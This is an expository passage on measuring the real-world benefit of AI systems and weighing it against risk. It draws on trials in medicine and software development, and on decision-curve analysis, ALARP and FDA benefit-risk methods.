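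Microsoft's researchers had to rethink what to measure when they built PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is nearby. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* reports that the face-recognition model had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests, but the complete system recognised only 10% of people in realistic footage, where they often weren't facing the camera. The team then measured how long it took for the child to hear a person's name, because the glasses were meant to let the child say hello first. Missing a face mattered little, since the child could look up and try again, but hearing the names of people who had already left confused the children badly.

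### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much a model's ability benefits the person using it. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

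When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they named one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants then named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. People without a chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

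The transcripts help explain the losses. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only a third of these were right, and participants were poor at picking the right one. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

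Tests without real users did not predict any of this. The models usually passed when tested on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models simulating patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

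The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic. The models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models. A developer could reduce the losses by making the chatbot ask better questions, but would need to test it with people to see whether that worked.

### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

Evidence of benefit becomes stronger as the comparison gets fairer and as the measured outcome gets closer to what people care about. The usual kinds rank roughly as follows:

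| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | What the model can do on fixed questions | Whether anyone would be better off | High to build, low to rerun |
| Simulated cases | How people use the system on realistic tasks | Whether they would act the same way when it matters | Low with simulated users, moderate with real ones |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether outcomes changed after launch | Whether the system caused the change | Low if the organisation already records outcomes |
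| Staggered rollout | The effect, if late starters are a fair comparison for early ones | Effects that appear after every site has started | Moderate |
| Randomised trial | The average effect on the chosen outcome in that setting | Rare effects, other settings and later versions | High |

Bean and colleagues made the comparison fair by assigning people at random, but their study is weaker in another respect because it used imaginary cases of illness.

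Before-and-after comparisons are popular because they need no separate comparison group. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, show how these comparisons can make a harmful system look useful. Suppose the medical practice was already improving, and doctors read 46%, 49%, 52% and 55% of dangerous messages within an hour in the four months before launch. In the next four months they read 56%, 57%, 58% and 59%. The average rose from 50.5% to 57.5%, an apparent gain of seven points. But if the earlier trend had continued, the average would have reached 62.5%, so the system may have lowered it by five points. Extending the earlier trend is better than comparing two averages, though the trend might not have lasted.

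In a staggered rollout, some sites start earlier than others, and the late starters are used to estimate what would have happened without the system. If the measured outcome rises from 50% to 60% at the early clinics and from 52% to 58% at the clinics still waiting, the estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. If the keenest clinics volunteer to go first, they might have improved more anyway. Choosing the order by lot removes that problem and makes the rollout a kind of randomised trial.

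Wilder and Zhou want researchers running a randomised trial to publish in advance what they will measure, so they can't search the results afterwards for something that improved. Researchers should also check that the trial is large enough to detect a plausible effect. Wilder and Zhou distinguish trials from pilots, which are good for finding out whether a system works in practice but are usually too small and change too much to measure its effect.

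The researchers must also decide what to randomise. If the county housing office put only some applicants through its AI queue, they might get faster decisions by overtaking the others. The trial would then show a benefit even if the office helped no more households in total. The office could avoid this by choosing at random each week whether to use the queue for everyone or no one.

### Breast screening in Sweden

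Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested a method in which software gave each mammogram a risk score, sent about 90% of them to one radiologist and the riskier ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

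Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a later increase of 29% in cancers found, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm.

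The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening either missed these cancers or they grew quickly afterwards. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cases). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

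The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening is not much worse than screening without AI. The researchers had set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the method passed narrowly. AI-supported screening probably reduces interval cancers, but the trial doesn't prove the claim of fewer missed cancers in Lund University's headline, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance.

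Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Finding more harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity, so the increase alone can't rule out overtreatment. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers, which can spread, but not for cancers still confined to where they began.

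Studies without random assignment in Germany and Denmark, summarised in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025), also found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI, as the Swedish trial did. In the German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced. False alarms in Denmark also fell, from 2.39% to 1.63%, while the Swedish trial found no change. The Danish software may have been better at avoiding false alarms, or something else in the programme may have improved at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

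The reduction in reading work is the most certain benefit. Radiologists are scarce, so a method that finds about as many dangerous cancers, or more, while taking 44% less of their time would be worth having even if interval cancers did not fall.

### Programmers who felt faster

People who use a system every day can misjudge whether it helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Working at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, they recruited 16 experienced programmers who contributed to large public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools for each one.

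The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The programmers defined each task before learning whether they could use AI. Otherwise, they could have split the same work into more tasks when using AI, which would have made AI appear to help. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task. Counting lines would therefore have suggested a large gain, even though they worked more slowly.

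The result applies to people who already knew their projects very well, having worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The participants accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and repairing the rest. The tools, mostly based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the real saving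 is probably larger.

One practical reason to measure benefit early is that once people depend on a system, researchers have trouble finding anyone willing to do the job without it, and the work people do without it may no longer resemble ordinary work. To address these problems, METR is considering running shorter and better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none.

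Surveys are cheaper than experiments but rely on self-assessment, which proved unreliable in the first experiment. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both can be right, because people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building a chart tool that would have taken a week without AI, and that nobody would have bothered to build. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to examine published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

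AI very probably saves many programmers time now, but none of these studies gives a reliable figure for how much.

### More code, and somewhat more software

Faster programming helps other people only if it leads to software they can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. The researchers compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many programmers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

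A company can accurately report very different benefits from the same AI tools, depending on what it measures. After programmers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they saved 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions. The differences were even larger for agents that work alongside a programmer, which raised the number of lines of code by 741%, the number of proposed changes to projects by 65% and the number of releases by 20%.

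The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the effort behind a release, and reviewing, testing and launching take the other 60%. If AI made writing code instantaneous, the team could produce at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as many releases. The elasticity of substitution measures how well extra code can make up for scarce human effort. When it is below 1, even unlimited output at one stage gives only a limited gain in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25.

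The researchers also examined four large app stores. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any. People may need time to discover good new apps, or the extra apps may not be very good. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which may account for much of the benefit. Programmers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted AI just as they were about to get busier. The researchers matched them on 12 weeks of earlier activity and found no similar effect for coding tools without AI, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

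### Better records in Kenya, faster appointments in China

The difference between good output and good outcomes also appears in medicine. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that comments on patients' records at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomised the 103 clinicians instead of the 9,691 patients, because a clinician who had learned something from the tool would still know it when treating the next patient.

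Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records preferred the work done with AI. With AI, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of almost the same tool, also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors over about 40,000 visits. In the later trial, however, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The mix of patients from the 16 clinics differed between the groups. After adjusting for this and for differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not establish whether patients recovered any better with AI.

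Clinicians may have ignored some useful advice. In a review of 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, experts rated 92% as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases.

The trial was also too small to detect an effect on the worst outcomes. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the event in the two groups and d is the difference to detect. About four in 1,000 patients in the comparison group went to hospital or died. To detect a fall to three in 1,000, p is 0.0035 and d is 0.001, so each group would need about 56,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that detecting modest effects on such events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against extending the trial.

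*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports good results from two hospitals in western China, in contrast to the British experiment with chatbots. The chatbot interviewed patients before an appointment and wrote a report for the specialist. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff, or go without.

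Appointments took 3.14 minutes on average for patients who had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.41 for those who hadn't used it. Specialists needed slightly longer to read the chatbot's reports, but their total time still fell by about 24%. Patients who had used the chatbot rated ease of communication with the doctor 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who hadn't. Help from staff made no difference to the results, and appointments were shorter at every level of education and income. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers compared notes from patients who had and hadn't used it, and found no systematic difference.

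The result was probably better because this chatbot asked the questions, so patients didn't have to know which symptoms mattered, and a specialist interpreted the answers. The trial slightly overstates the chatbot's benefit, because specialists in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have influenced their ratings. The trial did not measure whether they got healthier.

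### Access, speed and cost

Measures of medical outcomes and finished work miss many benefits. A system may help people get a service sooner, more cheaply or at all. A cheap second opinion can be valuable where people would otherwise get none. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. The Kenyan tool cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with it.

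Studies can easily miss the benefit of better access because they usually enrol people who have already reached the clinic. If a tool lets a clinic treat 20 more patients a day, the assessment should include those 20 and compare their outcomes with what would have happened without an appointment. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a useful way to judge quality in such places. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after comments from a language model. Doctors at the clinic saw the same patients and rated both versions without knowing which was which, and the researchers also ordered laboratory tests for common illnesses. This design compares the two plans fairly, although each patient can follow only one.

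Comfort is harder to value. Some of the programmers METR studied found work with AI less tiring, a benefit that timing their work does not measure. In METR's survey, the median worker would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay, an AI model estimated the salaries, and employers receive much of the value of the work.

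An assessor should also record who gets each benefit. In the Chinese trial, patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so their total time answering questions and talking to the doctor went up. The participating doctors saw 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues, but patients waited about as long as before. The hospital and the additional patients gained from the shorter appointments, while patients who would have been seen anyway mainly got a better conversation. Similarly, the 18 minutes VA says it saves on each form help veterans only if staff use the time to decide claims sooner or more carefully.

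### Signs of a bad benefit estimate

Buyers should be especially skeptical of a vendor's projections. Suppose a vendor expects its software to save 10 minutes on each of 50,000 letters a year, or about 8,300 hours. If staff then spend four minutes checking every letter and 40 minutes repairing one letter in 20, the average saving falls to four minutes per letter and the total to about 3,300 hours. The vendor's figure may be an honest measurement of drafting time, so the buyer should ask whether anyone has timed the whole job, with and without the software, in an office like its own.

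Assessors also go wrong when they treat outputs as outcomes. Alerts sent, messages sorted and lines of code written are easy to count because the software records them automatically, but they only measure how much the system does. An assessor who has to use such a measure should say what evidence connects it to changes in people's lives. The Kenyan trial suggests that even expert ratings of treatment plans may not be a close enough substitute for measuring recovery.

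Many assessments measure a system's harms but only assume its benefits. They may contain 30 pages on hazards and one sentence predicting greater efficiency. This imbalance could lead a cautious committee to reject a good system.

### The cost of delay

If a system works, every month without it does harm. The size of that harm is

cost of delay = people affected per month × benefit per person × months of delay

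If the best estimate from the Swedish trial applied to a country that screens a million women a year, using AI would prevent about 210 interval cancers among the women screened each year and save radiologists about 880,000 readings. A year's delay would forgo both benefits. Organisations tend to notice the harm from a delay much less than the harm from a bad launch, because nobody files an incident report for a cancer that the software would have found if the hospital had installed it.

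The trial's confidence interval ranges from AI preventing about 620 interval cancers to AI causing about 320 more. A health service that wanted to rule out an increase could wait for a larger study, but in the meantime it would lose the radiologists' time that AI would save, and perhaps the chance to prevent some cancers. Waiting makes sense when the new evidence has a good chance of changing the decision and a mistake would be hard to reverse, but less so when everybody already expects to go ahead.

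AI also changes faster than researchers can publish most trials. The British chatbot experiment collected its data in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2026, after better models had replaced all three it tested. The trial is still useful because its explanation, that patients leave out important facts and can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, gives developers something to fix and test in any later model. A small trial of the new version would also cost much less than starting from nothing.

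Organisations can often collect strong evidence without delaying the rollout. A region with 40 hospitals, for example, may have only enough technicians to install a system in four of them each month. If it chooses the order at random, it can fairly compare the hospitals that have started using the system with those still waiting.

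## Weighing risk against benefit

Such a comparison may well show that the new system is better in one way and worse in another, for example that it finds more ill patients but also raises more false alarms about healthy ones. Before the region installs it everywhere, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra ill patient it finds. No trial can determine that number, although many published scores depend on an unstated value for it.

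### A screening decision

Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people for a disease that 200 of them have. Its current method finds 120 of the 200 and raises 400 false alarms. An AI system would find 150 and raise 1,000 false alarms.

Accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to adopt the AI. Present practice makes 480 errors (80 missed cases and 400 false alarms), so it is 95.2% accurate, while the AI makes 1,050 errors and is 89.5% accurate. Ranking the options by accuracy would put present practice ahead of the AI, but it would put no screening ahead of both, because telling all 10,000 people that they are healthy would be 98% accurate.

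Relying on accuracy leads to this odd advice because it weights a missed case and a false alarm equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers, with a share above 50%.

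Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to state the exchange rate openly. Take one person whose chance of being ill is p. Acting on that chance, with a further test or a treatment, brings a benefit B if the person is ill and does harm H if the person is well. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. If t is the risk at which the two sides are equal, then, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows,

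H / B = t / (1 − t)

A doctor who would act at a risk of 10%, but no lower, is therefore treating the harm of one false alarm as a ninth of the benefit of finding one case. Multiplying the false alarms by this ratio puts them on the same scale as the cases found:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of ill people found, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and n is the number of people screened. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. The other options come out like this:

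| Risk at which one would act (t) | False alarms worth one case found | Present practice | AI system | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.0112 | 0.0130 | 0.0000 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | −0.0316 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0076 | 0.0039 | −0.0889 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0020 | −0.0100 | −0.2250 |

At a threshold probability of 2%, the AI's net benefit is equivalent to finding 130 of the ill people with no false alarms, compared with 112 for present practice. At 10%, present practice is better, at 76 compared with 39 for the AI. At 20%, the AI is worse than no screening.

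The AI finds 30 more cases and raises 600 more false alarms, so the two options tie when finding one more case is worth exactly 20 false alarms. The AI flags 630 more people in total, and ill people account for 30, or 4.8%, of that increase. A service for which 4.8% is the lowest risk worth acting on would neither gain nor lose by switching.

The right threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. Accepting 20 false alarms for each extra case found may be well worth it if those people get a cheap blood test, but would be reckless if they go straight to surgery. The same AI system could therefore be worth using in one clinic and not in another, even if its test scores are identical in both.

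These figures are based on a fixed alarm level for the AI. Many such systems output a probability, and the service can choose how high it must be to trigger a call. A service that would act only at a probability of 10% or higher should ask for the system's results at that setting before rejecting it.

### Choosing the exchange rate before the result

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes how to find a doctor's threshold for a biopsy, meaning the risk of serious cancer at which they would do one. Nearly everyone would skip the biopsy at a 1% risk and do it at 99%, but somewhere between those extremes the doctor becomes unsure. A doctor might say they would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. A man with young children may want a lower threshold than an older man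 who dislikes invasive procedures.

Evidence can partly determine the threshold. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of the people who take it. It does more good than harm only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. People still have to judge how bad the side effect is compared with a heart attack.

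People can weigh the same harms and benefits very differently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using the 5% threshold would accept up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

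Surgeons who disagree about the threshold can still agree to use the model, because it beat the default strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Among 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, using the model at a 10% threshold would have spared 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but wrongly steered 20 women with cancer towards conservative surgery. That threshold treats one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the operations avoided. The net benefit was equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations without missing any cancers.

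Accuracy would have been a poor guide here too. When Van Calster's team adjusted the model's probabilities to fit these patients better, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell.

In the invented screening case, whether the AI is better than present practice depends on the threshold. Vickers and colleagues advise calling the benefit unproven in such cases, or recommending the system only where people hold particular preferences. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the losses over the plausible thresholds. Present practice has slightly lower average losses if the health service considers anything from 2% to 10% plausible, but the AI does if the service narrows the range to 2% to 6%. Averaging helps when nobody can name an exact threshold, but someone still has to choose the range.

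This leaves plenty of room for manipulation. A vendor who has seen the screening results could argue that one case found is worth 30 false alarms, and a rival could argue for 10. Both numbers sound reasonable, and each produces the verdict its proponent wants. An unexplained threshold that falls just on the favourable side of the break-even point is grounds for suspicion. So is what Vickers and colleagues call a frequent misunderstanding, in which researchers find that a model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40% and then recommend acting at those risks. The best protection is to publish the range of thresholds, and the reasons for it, before anyone calculates the result.

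### Four decision rules

Decision-curve analysis is a simple form of *expected net benefit*. For each option, an organisation multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The main argument for this rule is that any other choice gives up some expected good. Vickers and colleagues compare two bus routes home that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. Someone in a hurry should take the faster one, even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

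The rule can also justify almost any harm if there are enough small benefits, so saving a minute for each of millions of people could outweigh someone's death. It requires a probability for every hazard, even those that nobody can estimate.

A *fixed limit* on a particular harm avoids such trades. The organisation sets a maximum probability or size for the harm and rejects any system that exceeds it, whatever the benefit. Staff can check a limit without putting a value on harms or benefits, and a manager under pressure to launch will find it harder to dismiss. But a limit that ignores the comparator can leave a worse process in place. Suppose the county housing office refused any system that failed more than 10 urgent households in every 100. The AI system fails 20, so the office would reject it and keep the clerks' current process, which fails 45.

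A third approach is to reduce risk *as far as reasonably practicable*. This is the main test in British workplace safety law, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the definition from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safeguard only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

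HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts this in money terms, using the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The explosion has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The expected harm over that time is £9,283 at 2003 values, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to that amount to remove the risk. Because the law favours safety, HSE multiplies the figure by a factor that depends on the danger. A factor above 10 is unlikely for this plant, so the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000.

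This rule suits safeguards such as restricting which records an AI system can open. It is less helpful for deciding whether to have the system at all, because it compares a safeguard with its cost, so a useless system with excellent safeguards could pass. HSE also counts only the costs that the owner bears. If a hospital added a human check that made patients wait longer for an answer, HSE would not count their lost time against the check. It would count any danger from the delay, because its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires owners to subtract risks that a safeguard transfers to other people.

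The last rule requires the system to be *safer than the comparator*. The public can easily understand a rule that driverless cars must kill fewer people than human drivers do. Nobody has to put a value on convenience, and if the rule works, overall safety can't get worse.

Most systems can do more than one kind of harm. In the screening case, the AI misses fewer ill people but alarms more healthy ones, so which option is safer depends on how much each error matters. The organisation must also decide how much proof to require. The best estimate from the Swedish breast-screening trial favoured AI, but the trial couldn't rule out an increase in interval cancers. A health service that required proof of greater safety would have had to refuse the software and give up the time it saved radiologists.

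In practice, regulators combine the rules. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) describes the usual arrangement in British industry. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and one below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between the two, the owner must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not allow owners to use a cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk above the upper limit.

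### How the FDA weighs medical devices

American device regulators have probably the most developed public account of how to weigh benefits and risks without a formula. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) sets out the factors in three groups:

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Its type, size, probability and duration |
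| Risk | The severity, number and rate of harmful events; their probability and duration; for diagnostic devices, the results of false positives and false negatives |
| Additional factors | Uncertainty; patients' own reports of their health; the nature of the disease; patients' willingness to take risks; alternative treatments; ways to reduce the risk; data collected after approval; whether the device is new and meets an unmet need |

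Both benefits and risks must be supported by scientific evidence, so a vendor can't win approval with a purely theoretical benefit. Reviewers record their reasoning on a worksheet. The agency doesn't set how much benefit is needed to offset a given amount of risk, and the guidance isn't binding on the agency or the companies.

Its examples show how the additional factors can decide a case. The agency rejected an implanted heart monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital but required a two-day stay to implant. Similar devices offered about the same benefit without an operation, and a net saving of one day did not justify the surgical risk. The agency also rejected a permanent birth-control implant that had worked well for two years with few injuries. The device had broken in a few women, which laboratory tests had not predicted. Its long-term effects were uncertain, removing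 it would require surgery, and women had safe alternatives.

By contrast, the agency approved a device for a rare and rapidly fatal cancer, although the device was no better than the standard treatment and may have been worse. Its side effects were milder, and the patients had little time left. Both decisions involved uncertainty, but the women considering the implant could easily choose something else and might have had to live with a mistake for decades.

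The hardest example is a hypothetical blood test for women with suspicious mammograms, who would normally all have a biopsy. In a study of 400 women, 100 of whom had cancer, the test cleared 228. Of these, 225 were healthy and could have avoided a biopsy, but three had cancer and would have been diagnosed later. The company argues that this 1.3% risk of cancer among cleared women is acceptable because doctors already advise women with a less worrying type of mammogram to wait, at a risk of about 2%.

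The agency replies that the missed cancers might be more serious in this group, and that nobody has established how to weigh a delayed diagnosis against an avoided biopsy. It might refuse approval but would probably consult an outside panel first. Decision-curve analysis makes the disagreement more precise. Because the test avoids 75 biopsies for each delayed diagnosis, it is worthwhile only for women who would decline a biopsy at a 1.3% risk of cancer. However, the lower end of the study's confidence interval is a test that catches only 91.5% of cancers. Such a test would delay eight or nine diagnoses instead of three, and the cleared women would have about a 3.6% risk of cancer, well above the company's own limit.

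The agency's approach can account for considerations that no formula includes, but two careful reviewers could fill in the same worksheet and disagree. The agency may accept more uncertainty for a novel device that meets an unmet need, partly because later versions may be better. This factor needs particular care with AI, because almost any AI vendor could promise better later versions. If a reviewer accepts more uncertainty for that reason, today's patients take risks for the benefit of future ones, and the reviewer should say so openly.

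### Prices for some harms, limits for others

RADE, the method that Abbas and colleagues proposed in 2026 for systems built on language models, uses a formula for harms that people can reasonably price and fixed limits for the rest. The priced part is

net value = U − λ × (running costs + retries + human review + Σ pₖ × Lₖ)

where U is the average value of correctly completed requests, pₖ is the probability of failure k on each request, Lₖ is the damage it does, and λ converts costs into the same units as U. A wrongly issued refund belongs here. A severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive records gets a maximum probability instead. A system that exceeds any limit is out, and the net values serve only to compare the remaining systems.

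The method subtracts cost from value instead of dividing value by cost, because a ratio can favour a system that costs little but completes few requests. Suppose one system costs one cent per request and completes 20% of requests, another costs ten cents per request and completes 90%, and each completed request is worth a dollar. Value divided by cost is 20 for the first system and 9 for the second. Net value per request is $0.19 for the first and $0.80 for the second, and most buyers would prefer the second.

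Abbas and colleagues recognise that whoever chooses the prices and limits largely determines the answer, and that the operator has an interest in all of them. They want regulators, independent reviewers or the affected communities to help choose them, and operators to publish the values with reasons. If nobody can agree on λ, the operator should show the results for a range of values. They caution that a favourable result does not prove that a harm is acceptable.

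RADE has no field results yet, and its limits need work in two ways. They apply to each request, so the amount of harm they permit grows with the number of requests. A limit of one severe error in a million requests allows about one every three years at a clinic with 1,000 requests a day, but ten a day at a service with ten million. An operator should therefore also limit the expected total number of severe errors. The limits also don't account for the comparator, so they could block a system that makes fewer severe errors than the staff it would assist. The operator could avoid this by measuring the staff's error rate before setting the limit.

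### When some people gain and others lose

A total can improve while some people end up worse off. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the screening case attend clinics with old scanners, whose images the AI reads badly. With the threshold at 2%, and net benefit expressed as the equivalent number of cases found without false alarms, the results might be:

| | New scanners (9,000 people) | Old scanners (1,000 people) | Everyone |
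|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found by present practice | 106 | 14 | 120 |
| Cases found by the AI | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| False alarms in present practice | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| False alarms from the AI | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Net benefit of present practice | 99 | 13 | 112 |
| Net benefit of the AI | 126 | 4 | 130 |

The total net benefit rises from 112 to 130, but patients at the old clinics lose more than two-thirds of their benefit. A report that gave only the total would make this look like a clear success. If the service used the AI with the new scanners and kept its present practice elsewhere, it would protect the smaller group and raise the total to 139.

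The service can't find such a solution if nobody has tested the system on the group that loses. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) cites an analysis of 130 FDA-approved medical AI devices, 93 of which had not been evaluated at more than one site. The paper adds that two ways of testing a system may themselves do the same total harm to participants but distribute it very differently.

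Sometimes no such solution exists, and helping most people means harming a few. One response is to require that nobody is worse off than before. Applied to individuals, this requirement would block almost every change, because the AI will miss some patients whom the present staff would have found, even if it finds many more in total. It is more practical when applied to groups that the assessor names in advance. Abbas and colleagues similarly require each limit on serious harm to hold separately for every affected group. They would let a company offer faster service to customers who pay more, but not safer service.

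Defenders of a single total could reply that protecting every group may lead to more deaths overall, and that people in the larger group matter just as much. This argument is strong when gains and losses are of the same kind, such as cancers found in one town and missed in another. It is weaker when the gains are small conveniences for many people and the losses are severe, or when the losing group already had the worst service. Either way, the person who accepts the risk should see each group's results before signing.

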